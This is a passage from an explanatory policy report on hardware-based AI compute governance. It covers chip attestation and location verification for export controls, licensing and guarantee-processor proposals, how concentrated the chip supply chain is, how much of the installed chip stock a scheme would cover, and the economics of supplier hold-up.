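# Risks of relying on a few chip suppliers for hardware-based AI governance

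## What hardware-based AI governance needs from chip makers

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development by monitoring or controlling the computing hardware it needs. That hardware is mostly AI chips, which are processors, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, that data centres use to train and run AI models. Governments already practise a simple form of compute governance. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most capable chips to China, and it relies on exporters to check each buyer against a government blacklist. Newer proposals would implement part of such rules through on-chip mechanisms, which are features in a chip or its firmware (the low-level code that starts and manages the chip) that report on the chip or limit its use.

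The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips in export classes 3A090 and 4A090 to report their location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. The bill leaves the technique open. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists export certificates, periodic check-ins with a server and software authentication among the ways a seller might comply. For a chip to report its location, someone has to put a secret key in it, write the code that responds to a server, and run the server. Congress does none of these things, so the plan depends on firms that are willing and able to do them.

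### Why governments look to hardware

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send abroad, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to supply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for governing through hardware mainly on this difference. It adds that the rules would affect few people, since high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large training runs are hard to hide because they need buildings and a lot of electricity, and that a regulator can count the operations a chip performs as a rough proxy for the capability of the resulting model.

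Chip manufacturing is also concentrated in a few firms. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues that a small group of allied countries could get a governance mechanism into every cutting-edge AI chip because the whole supply chain runs through those countries. On this view, the concentration that makes a governance scheme depend on a few suppliers also makes the scheme possible.

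The case for hardware-based governance may weaken over time. Developers keep getting the same capability from less computation, and they can distil a large model into a smaller one that falls below a legal threshold. Startups have also trained models of up to ten billion parameters on machines on different continents, connected by the ordinary internet. Those models are small by frontier standards, and Ansari treats it as an open question whether the method can keep up. Still, a scheme that takes until the 2030s to build will probably cover less of the AI development that matters than the same scheme would today.

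### How a chip proves what it is

A chip must prove its identity before its reports can be credible. It does this through attestation, in which it sends a signed statement of its identity and the software it runs. The chip signs the statement with a private key that never leaves it. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and the chip maker's certificate confirms that the public key belongs to a real chip. The part of the chip that holds the private key and the first code to run is called the root of trust, because every later security claim depends on it.

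*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how this works on the H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Nvidia keeps most of the relevant firmware closed, so much of the paper's evidence comes from intercepting traffic between Nvidia's driver and the chip.

1. During manufacture, the production line burns a Device Identity Key into fuses in the silicon. The key is unique to that GPU, nobody can change it afterwards, and only one security engine on the chip can read it.
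2. Nvidia signs a certificate for the key. Above that certificate stand a provisioner certificate, a model certificate and finally Nvidia's own root certificate.
3. When the GPU starts, each piece of firmware checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece before letting it run. On some boards the sequence begins in a separate part, a controller from the firm Microchip. The GPU then mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware (cryptographic fingerprints of the code) to derive a second key, the Attestation Key.
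4. A verifier, which is a program on the customer's side, collects the certificates and traces them up to its own stored copy of Nvidia's root. It asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. Then it sends a challenge, normally a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer. The GPU replies with a report of up to 64 measurements, which it signs with the Attestation Key.
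5. The verifier downloads from another Nvidia server the values that genuine firmware ought to produce, and compares them with the report. If one doesn't match, the GPU fails.

Nvidia issues the certificates, signs the firmware and runs both servers. A regulator can write its own verifier and keep its own copy of the root certificate, but this only confirms that Nvidia vouches for the chip. Outsiders have limited ability to check the chip independently. When Gu and colleagues switched an H100 into its protected mode and scanned its control registers from an untrusted machine, 1,042 fields still returned non-zero values. Nvidia publishes no description of most of these registers, so the researchers could only ask the company to explain why they remain exposed.

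Attestation also underpins the secure enclave, a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. A developer could use one to prove something about a training run, for instance that it stayed below a computing threshold, without showing anyone the model. Nvidia cannot supply this alone, because its enclave works only with one on the main processor, from Intel or AMD. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a verifier for Blackwell, the generation after the H100, that needs both an Intel statement about the software environment and an Nvidia report on the GPU. The paper also describes protection that now covers the links between several GPUs. Ansari, relying on earlier sources, had named the lack of such protection as the central limit on using enclaves for frontier training.

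However, chip makers built these enclaves for cloud customers who distrust their provider, which makes them an awkward fit for export control, where the party under suspicion owns the chip and has physical access to it. Gu and colleagues note that the design does not attempt to defend against someone who opens the package and probes the silicon, or against an owner who cuts the machine off.

### How a chip proves where it is

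A location check adds timing to attestation. A landmark, meaning a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the one-way trip took T milliseconds, the chip can be at most D = 200 × T kilometres away.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), works through an example using real network timings and a landmark in Osaka. A reply from a chip in a Tokyo data centre takes 4.665 ms one way, so the chip must be within 933 km of the landmark, which rules out China. If the Japanese buyer has quietly resold the chip to a firm in Shanghai, the reply takes 24.24 ms, so the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 km and the regulator can no longer rule out China. The slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is in China, but it gives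 the regulator a reason to investigate.

Response times can show that a chip is near but not that it is far. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) formally states the reason, which is that whoever controls the machine can add delay but cannot push the time below what physics allows. IAPS worries about dark fibre, private cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. Leasing a strand between Kaliningrad and Gdansk might cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which is little to a state or a large smuggler. Dark fibre is a real concern if the regulator bases its cut-off on ordinary traffic times, but less so if it uses the strict bound set by the speed of light in fibre. Shanghai is roughly 1,360 km from Osaka, so even a perfectly straight cable could not bring the one-way time below about 6.8 ms, still well above Tokyo's 4.665 ms. A faster connection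 would need radio or laser links. A regulator could guard against those too by using the speed of light in a vacuum, but IAPS's rough experiments suggest that chips in their declared locations would then fail the test perhaps more than half the time.

It is probably easier to attack other parts of the scheme than the distance bound, which comes from physics. Someone who takes control of a third of the landmarks can shift a chip's apparent position by around 700 km, according to a figure IAPS cites. The chip's identity depends on a secret key from the chip maker, so someone who extracts that key could move the chip to Shanghai and have an ordinary computer in Tokyo answer for it. The method in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* is meant to work without the maker's key by recognising each chip from physical quirks in its silicon. It placed a recent Nvidia chip to within 79 km and an older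 one to within 298 km, depending on how near the closest landmark was. However, its guarantees are weaker, and it suits owners who cooperate.

In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, chip makers such as Nvidia or AMD write the firmware update and set up the landmark servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, periodically asks for a check, and the exporter or the end user sends the ping. The government measures nothing itself in this plan, but it could. IAPS's paper had left open whether chip makers or an agency should do the verifying, and its landmarks are off-the-shelf machines. The commonly cited estimate is 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A government could afford that, and the servers are the part of the scheme for which it has the least reason to depend on a supplier.

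Only the chip maker can sign the firmware. IAPS thinks the security modules already in Nvidia and AMD chips could likely verify location after a firmware update, and Avellar and Grunewald put the development cost under $1 million. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, about the same as the bill's deadline of 180 days after enactment. Avellar and Grunewald allow about a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years. The latter also warns that the H100's protection against reinstalling older firmware is probably not secure enough. If so, an update would catch careless smugglers, but determined ones could go back to a version without the location check, and catching them might require new chips. Most of the optimistic figures come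 from a single institute, IAPS. No version of the check works until someone installs the chip and connects it to a network.

### Licences, meters and guarantee processors

Location checks only report where a chip is, while other proposals would measure its work or stop it. Ansari sorted 20 hardware-level mechanisms into four tiers of readiness: deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, and speculative. The mechanisms Ansari rates as deployable now, which include cloud billing records, power monitoring, site inspections and export controls, require no new chip features. Software location checks and attestation on existing commercial enclaves are near-term. Almost every mechanism that could count or halt a computation inside the chip still needs research.

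Expiring licences are the most forceful proposal. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a chip that uses up its licence as it works, or as time passes, and slows down or switches off when the licence runs out. In a design from the research organisation RAND, an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its performance. Intel has already sold a similar product, processors with features that customers pay to unlock. CNAS's earlier report suggests shipping a first version as a firmware update to chips bound for risky destinations, then using hardened silicon in later generations. Either the manufacturer or a regulator would issue the renewal key, and whoever issues it could turn off another country's data centre. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that gives one government this power.

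The cheapest of three designs for metering, or counting operations inside the chip, reuses counters that the H100 already contains. These might be enough for a regulator working with cooperative cloud companies, but engineers built them for debugging, and a chip's owner can access them through firmware. A second design scatters thousands of tiny security blocks over the chip, each of which checks a licence and controls a piece of essential logic. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about half a percent of an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block is enough once designers add protection against attacks that read secrets from power use or disturb the circuit with voltage spikes.

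The remaining design, the guarantee processor, is the most ambitious. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, open-source processor. All data would pass through the second processor, which could count, encrypt or block it. An attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the secrets and blow fuses on the AI chip, permanently disabling it. The processor would require a firmware update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, and block the chip from working without one. Each update would need signatures from a set number of authorised parties, such as several governments, so that no single party could impose a rule. To prevent the group from tightening the rules indefinitely, an owner could fall back on a permanent minimal rule, such as a cap on the number of connected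 chips.

This is the only proposal here that deliberately takes the signing of governance firmware away from the chip maker, but it replaces that dependence with others. Someone has to build the enclosures and extra processors under monitoring that satisfies all the parties, and the chip designer still has to make its product work with them. Petrie and colleagues expect the research to take several years, and nobody has yet measured how much routing a frontier chip's traffic through a gatekeeper slows the chip.

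The usual estimate, from CNAS, is that this work would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years. It would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Counting from April 2026, when Ansari's survey appeared, that gives a range from late 2031 to 2034. Ansari estimates that concentrated manufacturing will stop giving governments leverage around 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. These numbers are rough, and the tiers and dates reflect one researcher's reading of the literature. The CNAS estimate also assumes that the leading firms put in the effort, so it doesn't apply to firms that are unwilling.

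### The firms a scheme cannot do without

Even a state laboratory that can dissect a chip and edit its circuits must do so one chip at a time, whereas a back door inserted during design, packaging or manufacturing goes into every chip of the production run. Ansari rates such back doors as the more serious threat from states. The traditional answer is trusted fabrication, which means manufacturing in a plant that a government has accredited as safe from tampering, theft of designs and foreign control. This works only if such a plant can make the chip in question, and AI chips have to be made by one of the few leading-edge foundries (companies that manufacture other firms' designs).

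For the location scheme, with the enclave included, the points of dependence are these:

| Role | Who fills it | What the scheme needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Nvidia, AMD or a rival | A sound root of trust, and room in the design for any new mechanism |
| Certificate issuer | The designer | Honest certificates for each key, and prompt revocation |
| Firmware signer | The designer | A signature on every update, including any change to the government's rule |
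| Server operator | The designer, under current plans | Landmarks, revocation answers and reference measurements |
| Foundry | TSMC, for Nvidia | Silicon that matches the design, with nothing added |
| Memory maker | Suppliers of high-bandwidth memory | Parts without which the chip cannot ship, and in which its data sits unencrypted while it works |
| Main processor maker | Intel or AMD | The other half of the enclave's attestation |
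| Maker of the external root of trust | Microchip, on some Nvidia boards | The first check when the chip starts |

On an Nvidia chip, one company fills the first four rows. This exposes a governance scheme to three risks.

Fragility is the risk that the scheme fails because one supplier fails, leaves the market or ships a flaw. For example, researchers repeatedly broke the protections of SGX, Intel's older enclave, with attacks such as Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. Each time, a scheme that accepted only SGX attestations would have had no other attestations to rely on.

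Capture means bending a rule or its enforcement towards the interests of the firm the rule governs, or of a state that controls that firm. If Nvidia ran the landmarks, its staff would decide how slow a reply must be to count as suspicious, and every suspicious reply might point to one of Nvidia's own customers. A generous cut-off would weaken enforcement even if nobody falsified anything.

Supplier bargaining power is the most ordinary of the three. Its most severe form is hold-up, a supplier's ability to demand better terms once the buyer has committed and cannot easily switch. If the government has written location reports into its export licences and now wants a check every hour instead of every month, only the maker can sign the update for chips already in the field, and it can ask for something in return. CNAS in effect proposed making a concession at the outset, with the Commerce Department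 promising firms access to export markets in exchange for security features. Before the chips ship, the government can still withhold that access if the features are missing, but afterwards it has much less to withhold.

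## How narrow the supply is and why some see that as an advantage

How much these risks matter depends on how many firms could do each job. The five main layers of AI chip supply are designers, foundries, makers of the lithography machines that foundries use to print patterns onto silicon with light, memory makers, and packaging plants. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that feed the processor data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle, and packaging plants join the memory and processor into one unit. Analysts measure some layers by revenue and others by computing power, and the choice can change which firm looks dominant.

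### How many firms there are at each layer

Five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power, according to estimates in *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI. Most designers don't publish exact sales, so Epoch estimates them from company accounts, analysts and press reports. To compare different chips, it converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on paper, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The estimates are rough, and most of the 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two.

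AI chip design is less concentrated in Nvidia than *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) suggests when it describes the chain as essentially Nvidia in design and TSMC in fabrication. At the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing power than any other company, and Epoch AI attributes its lead to TPUs, which Google designs. Measured by spending, Nvidia's share would probably look larger than its share of computing power, because Epoch prices an Nvidia chip at what the customer pays, which includes Nvidia's profit, but a TPU at what Google pays supply partners such as Broadcom.

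A governance scheme that ran only on Nvidia's firmware would miss much of Google's chip fleet, the largest in the world. If Google wrote its own version, it would be vouching for chips that it designs, owns and operates, which looks like a worse capture problem than Nvidia vouching for its customers' chips.

Foundries are easier to measure. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives the combined revenue of the ten largest for the second quarter of 2026, and TSMC took about three quarters of it. The Herfindahl index turns shares like these into one number. It squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the squares:

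H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A market with a single firm scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 1,000. Squaring the market shares gives large firms most of the weight, so the score suits a buyer worried about depending on the largest one. The table applies the formula to TrendForce's figures, as reported by Focus Taiwan and, for TSMC, by 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026).

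| Foundry | Revenue, Q2 2026 | Share of revenue | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | $40.2 billion | 72.5% | 5,256.3 |
| Samsung (South Korea) | $3.26 billion | 5.9% | 34.8 |
| SMIC (China) | $3.01 billion | 5.4% | 29.2 |
| UMC (Taiwan) | $2.18 billion | 3.9% | 15.2 |
| GlobalFoundries (US) | $1.79 billion | 3.2% | 10.2 |
| Huahong (China) | $1.27 billion | 2.3% | 5.3 |
| Tower (Israel) | $0.46 billion | 0.8% | 0.6 |
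| Sum | | 94.0% | 5,352 |

Firms smaller than Tower hold the remaining 6% of the market and could add at most about five points to the index. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which here is about 1.9. TSMC accounts for 98% of the index.

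Even this understates the concentration that matters for AI. The revenue covers every kind of chip, including older types for televisions and laptops, and several firms in the table don't make the most advanced chips. Ansari counts only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as makers of cutting-edge logic chips, which include AI processors, as of 2023. If a designer could choose only between TSMC and Samsung, and their revenues roughly reflected their shares of cutting-edge logic production, the index would be about 8,600.

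The market has also become more concentrated. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* shows TSMC rising from 66% in the third quarter of 2024 to 72% in the last quarter of 2025, while Samsung slipped from 9% to 7%. Concentration, measured by summing the squared shares of the five firms it names, rose from about 4,500 to 5,300 over that period. Rivals do have competitive technology. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought out chips on the newest 2-nanometre generation before TSMC. But those were a laptop processor and a phone processor, so they don't yet show that either firm can make large AI chips in volume for outside customers.

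The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, as Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* notes, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for that layer is 10,000.

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Its supply is less concentrated than that of lithography but under more immediate strain, because memory of all kinds was short in mid-2026. Making high-bandwidth memory also takes foundry capacity. Samsung uses an advanced process to make its base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of each memory stack, and TrendForce attributes part of the growth of Samsung's foundry business in the second quarter of 2026 to orders for these dies.

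The main concern with packaging is its location. Asia manufactured and packaged about three quarters of the world's chips in 2022, according to *Semiconductors* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but according to Ben Thompson's *TSMC Risk* in Stratechery, these had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. A war or blockade around Taiwan would therefore interrupt the supply of some chips that TSMC makes in the United States.

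Supply is tight even without a war. TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines, which make most AI processors, ran at full capacity in the second quarter of 2026. The company spent $41 billion on plants and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected this spending to add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027, because a new plant takes two to three years to build.

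Thompson thinks TSMC's caution about building plants is rational, because nearly all of a foundry's costs are fixed and a plant without orders loses a lot of money. But that caution leaves customers without chips they could have used. Thompson thinks only a credible competitor would make TSMC build faster, yet each customer has good reason to stay, because getting a chip to work on another foundry's process takes years. A regulator that needed a new chip with governance features would face the same queue at TSMC and the same years of work to switch foundries.

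### Custom chips, new plants and Chinese supply

Nearly every major AI company is making its own chips or considering it. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have chip programmes, and OpenAI has unveiled a chip for running trained models, developed with Broadcom. Anthropic is reportedly talking to Samsung about a chip, and Google is putting its TPUs on sale to outside customers, including Anthropic. Part of the motive is bargaining power, and Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told Axios that buyers want "something in my pocket" when they negotiate with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

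These projects increase the number of companies designing chips but not the number of factories making them. The new chips compete with Nvidia's for the same foundry capacity, packaging and memory, and all leading-edge plants depend on ASML's machines to print them. Rasgon estimates that a company that starts designing now won't have chips for about three years. Most of these firms still buy Nvidia GPUs.

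With more custom chips in use, a security flaw at Nvidia or its refusal to cooperate with a regulator would affect a smaller share of the world's AI chips. But the regulator would have to obtain the same location check from at least half a dozen designers, some of whom would be writing it for chips that nobody else uses.

New American plants would reduce dependence on Taiwan if they are finished on time. The Commerce Department estimates that the projects it subsidises will raise the US share of leading-edge logic manufacturing from 0% in 2022 to 20% by 2030. In June 2025 it certified one of these plants, in Arizona, as complete. However, the programme's milestones run to October 2033, and GAO estimates that it takes two to five years to get a single plant working.

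The 20% estimate may already be too high. It predates August 2025, when Commerce removed the outstanding milestones from Intel's six projects in exchange for an equity stake. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the projects now count as complete once Intel has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, so completion no longer shows the government how much the plants can produce. Another company has delayed two projects by two years. By April 2026, recipients had met all their binding deadlines but fallen behind on some expected dates, and Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, about 42% of the direct funding. Commerce has also cancelled or paused awards under a national advanced packaging programme, although it still subsidises nine projects in assembly, testing and packaging.

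These plants will spread production over more territory, and a US agency could more easily accredit them for trusted fabrication. But they won't add many firms. TSMC received the largest share of the money in the first round of awards, almost 32% including loans, followed by Intel, Micron and Samsung. The plants should therefore reduce the risk from a shock in Taiwan much more than they reduce TSMC's bargaining power.

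China is the most likely source of chips from outside the present chain. The designers whose sales Epoch AI tracks include two Chinese companies, Huawei and Cambricon (*Methodology*, 2026). In its separate data on chip ownership, Epoch AI assigns every Huawei chip to Chinese customers because it found no evidence of significant sales abroad. Revenue at SMIC, China's largest foundry, grew 20% in a single quarter of 2026. TrendForce attributes that growth to laptop makers building up stocks, to chips that surround AI processors in a server, and to the shortage of memory. It doesn't mention AI processors, so the growth is weak evidence of how many AI processors China can make.

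Experts disagree about how far behind China is in chipmaking. Ansari reviews one author who places Chinese manufacturing generations behind in key segments such as extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology in ASML's best machines, and another who finds domestic chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. Both could be right, because poor equipment probably affects how many good chips a country can make more than whether it can make them at all. Quantity matters more for governance, because a large training run needs thousands of chips.

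### The case for keeping the supply narrow

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) are the usual source for the view that this concentration helps. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that computing power is easy to detect, withhold and measure, and that a few firms dominate chip design, advanced lithography and manufacture. They also call the supply chain inelastic, meaning that output responds slowly to demand. This matters for enforcement because a buyer refused by the existing suppliers cannot quickly commission a replacement.

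On this view, governments should prefer to regulate sellers, because rules for a few designers and foundries reach almost every buyer of AI chips without having to bind thousands of companies in many countries. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide making chips below 14 nanometres as of 2023. Inspectors could plausibly watch all of them and record each chip as it left. Those records would supply the entries for an international chip registry, one of the mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues discuss.

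*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) outlines how such oversight might work for chips with the guarantee processors described earlier. An international body would register the plants, the chip-making equipment, the chips and the data centres. Inspectors from each major bloc would stay on site, and machines in the plant could block production of any other design unless the body authorised it. Testers would take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and image some of them in detail to look for hidden changes.

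The sampling arithmetic is simple. If testers pick each device with probability p, and an attacker has slipped n altered devices into the output, the chance that the testers pick none of the altered ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this comes to 63%, assuming that a test always recognises an altered device. It exceeds 99% for 5,000 altered devices and is below 10% for 100. Sampling at the factory therefore works well against someone who needs a large secret cluster, but poorly against someone who needs a few compromised chips, for instance to extract a model, which Aarne and Petrie think might take only one device. The method also requires inspectors to know every plant, so it gets harder with each plant that opens outside the system.

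In *The Closing Window*, published in August, Barnett (2026) asks what governments would have to preserve now to be able to halt or slow AI development later. The envisaged regime would forbid training runs above a computing threshold, gather large clusters into monitored data centres, and track new chips to ensure they go only to those centres. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" and urges governments to protect it, chiefly with export controls on chip-making equipment. At a minimum, Barnett argues, the equipment should go only to countries likely to accept verification in future.

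Much of this argument is about timing. Barnett expects that tracking new chips will be much easier than finding ones already sold, and that governments would struggle to regain control over production once they lost it. A government can therefore let a narrow supply spread later, but it probably can't narrow the supply again once it has spread. A manufacturing method that didn't need giant plants would break the scheme, but Barnett thinks one is unlikely soon because new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature.

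This argument supports having few plants and few equipment suppliers, but it doesn't require a single designer to hold the signing keys. Inspectors could count chips as they leave TSMC's plants whether the chips carried certificates from Nvidia, Google or AMD. The risks of capture and hold-up described earlier come mainly from the design layer, so a policymaker could consistently want several designers and few factories. Custom chips are currently producing that arrangement, but for commercial reasons and without any governance features in mind.

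### Why the advantage may not last or be usable

Ansari accepts that concentration makes export controls and registries feasible but warns that such plans are "building on a foundation it cannot control". China is investing heavily in its own chips to end its dependence, and today's dominant firms did not gain their position through the policies of the governments that now want to use their leverage. If the governance features take longer to develop than the concentration lasts, governments will have good designs but no supplier they can require to build them.

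Controls could also speed up the loss. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up the rival state's own innovation and very lax ones allow smuggling, so the best policy lies somewhere between. Such a model shows that the effect is possible, but not how large it is. Sastry and colleagues had already listed decoupling, or building a separate supply chain to escape controls, among the risks of their own proposal.

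Barnett proposes restricting equipment, since a country without advanced lithography machines can't easily build the separate chain. Thompson disagrees with much of the case for export controls but agrees on this point. He would stop selling chip-making equipment to Chinese plants but let Chinese companies buy both Nvidia's chips and TSMC's manufacturing. He reasons that if the United States alone had AI that gave it a decisive military advantage, China's best move might be to destroy TSMC's plants, which it could do with missiles and without an invasion. If China depended on those plants, it would have a reason to leave them standing. Thompson's argument is speculative, but it points to a risk that the governance literature tends to omit, which is that using the concentration of supply to deny a rival chips gives that rival a motive to attack the place where they are made.

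Even while the concentration lasts, governments can use it only if the firms cooperate or the law compels them. Gomes argues that adoption, more than technical feasibility, limits hardware-based governance, and that securing the participation of Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD before any mandate exists "is the hard part". Concentration also makes each refusal more damaging. If TSMC refused to take part, a scheme would cover few new AI chips, whereas it would still cover 90% of them if one of ten equal suppliers refused.

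Gomes expects self-interest to persuade the firms, because one international standard would be cheaper for them than many national ones and because governments could offer wider export markets in return. Gomes cites as a precedent the Validated End User programme, under which the US government has since 2007 let approved foreign entities receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment, provided they accept monitoring. The programme is weak evidence about chip makers because it imposes duties on buyers and makes selling easier, while an on-chip mechanism would require sellers to change their products and perhaps to report on their own customers.

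Barnett assumes that governments can require what they need, which is reasonable when a state has authority over the firm, but the relevant firms are under different governments. Nvidia is American, TSMC is Taiwanese, ASML is Dutch, and two of the three main memory makers are South Korean. The United States has extended its controls to ASML's machines, so it can reach foreign suppliers, but persuading allies takes time and gives each of them a say in the terms.

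### How much of the stock a scheme would cover

The share of AI chips that the scheme covers depends on the chips already in use and on how quickly any outside supplier grows, so it may differ from 90% even if the suppliers who accept governance make 90% of new computing power in the first year.

A worked example needs a starting stock. Designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The other assumptions are illustrative:

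- All suppliers together sell 20 million H100-equivalents in year one, of which 18 million carry the governance mechanism and 2 million come from the outside supplier.
- The governed suppliers' annual output grows by 50% a year.
- The outside supplier's annual output grows by 50%, doubles or triples each year, depending on the case.
- None of the original 20 million carries the mechanism. No chip retires, and nobody disables the mechanism on a governed chip.

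In the case where the outside supplier doubles its output every year, the governed suppliers sell 18 × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + 1.5³) = 146.25 million over four years, and the outside supplier sells 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 30 million. The governed share of the stock is

146.25 ÷ (146.25 + 30 + 20) = 74.5%.

| Governed share of installed stock | Outside supplier grows 50% a year | Outside supplier doubles each year | Outside supplier triples each year |
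|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| End of year 2 | 64% | 63% | 62% |
| End of year 3 | 74% | 72% | 65% |
| End of year 4 | 80% | 75% | 59% |

Even if the outside supplier never gains market share, the scheme covers only 80% of the stock after four years, because the old chips are ungoverned. Gomes argues that this problem solves itself if all new hardware meets the standard, because the ungoverned fraction falls as the old stock loses importance, as happened in the phase-outs of leaded gasoline and ozone-destroying chemicals. The first column supports this. In the last column, coverage rises for three years and then falls, because the outside supplier adds ungoverned chips faster than growth reduces the old chips' share of the stock.

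The result also depends on how fast the governed firms grow. If they too doubled their output every year, coverage after four years would reach 84%. Doubling may be closer to the truth than 50% growth. TSMC (2026) reported first-half revenue up 35.6% from a year earlier, and each new generation of chips does more computing per dollar. Epoch also notes that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of all the computing power ever sold, which implies that the stock has been growing very fast.

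High percentage coverage can also leave a dangerous number of chips ungoverned. In the doubling case, 75% coverage leaves 50 million H100-equivalents ungoverned, two and a half times the total sold by the end of 2025. Epoch's researcher estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million at that date, so an actor who gathered a tenth of the ungoverned chips would have more computing power than the three companies had then. Barnett argues that a large enough number of untracked chips can defeat a regime even when most chips are easy to track. A fixed number of ungoverned chips also becomes more worrying as training gets more efficient.

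A census of old chips would close part of the gap. Aarne and Petrie propose one based on chip makers' records, with some chips sent back for retrofitting. They expect wide coverage because a few large companies own most of the stock. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If registering and inspecting those companies' old chips counted as governing them, coverage in the doubling case would rise from 75% to 82%.

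Most of what remained would be the outside supplier's own output, which a census of existing owners would not cover. Aarne and Petrie concede that no technical mechanism could stop a country with independent production from making chips without the governance features, so the thresholds would need continual renegotiation. Barnett and Ansari disagree largely about how fast that supplier would grow. Barnett thinks equipment controls can slow it, and in the example, tripling rather than doubling changes the result by 15 percentage points by the fourth year. If Yoon and colleagues' model is right and overly strict controls spur the rival on, the same policy could have the opposite effect.

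## What economic theory says about depending on one supplier

A narrow supply chain helps a government only if its firms do what the government asks, so the terms those firms can demand matter as much as their number. Economists have studied this kind of dependence since the 1970s, mostly in dealings between private firms. Their central idea is that a buyer can start with many possible suppliers and lose that choice by investing in one.

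### How hold-up works

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain hold-up with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher and charges $5,500 a day, which just covers the $4,000 needed to pay off the press and the $1,500 needed to run it. Once the press is in place, the best alternative customer would pay only $3,500 a day. The publisher can then claim that business is bad and cut its payment almost to $3,500, and the owner will still do better to accept than to look elsewhere. Economists call the $2,000 difference between the two prices an appropriable quasi-rent. The owner needed this income to justify the investment, but the publisher can take it once the owner has invested.

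The owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that can't print today loses today's sales, so the owner can falsely claim a breakdown or unusually high repair costs and ask for more than $5,500. Klein and his co-authors think this helps explain why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't. A book's printing can wait a few weeks, and a press anywhere in the country can do it.

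A supplier can have this power without being a monopoly. Even if a hundred press owners competed for the publisher's business, the winner would have power over the publisher afterwards. The same is true of AI chips, because only the maker can sign new firmware for chips already in use, however many firms compete to sell new ones. Custom chips from Google or Amazon give buyers more choice in future purchases, but Nvidia chips already in use would still depend on Nvidia for firmware.

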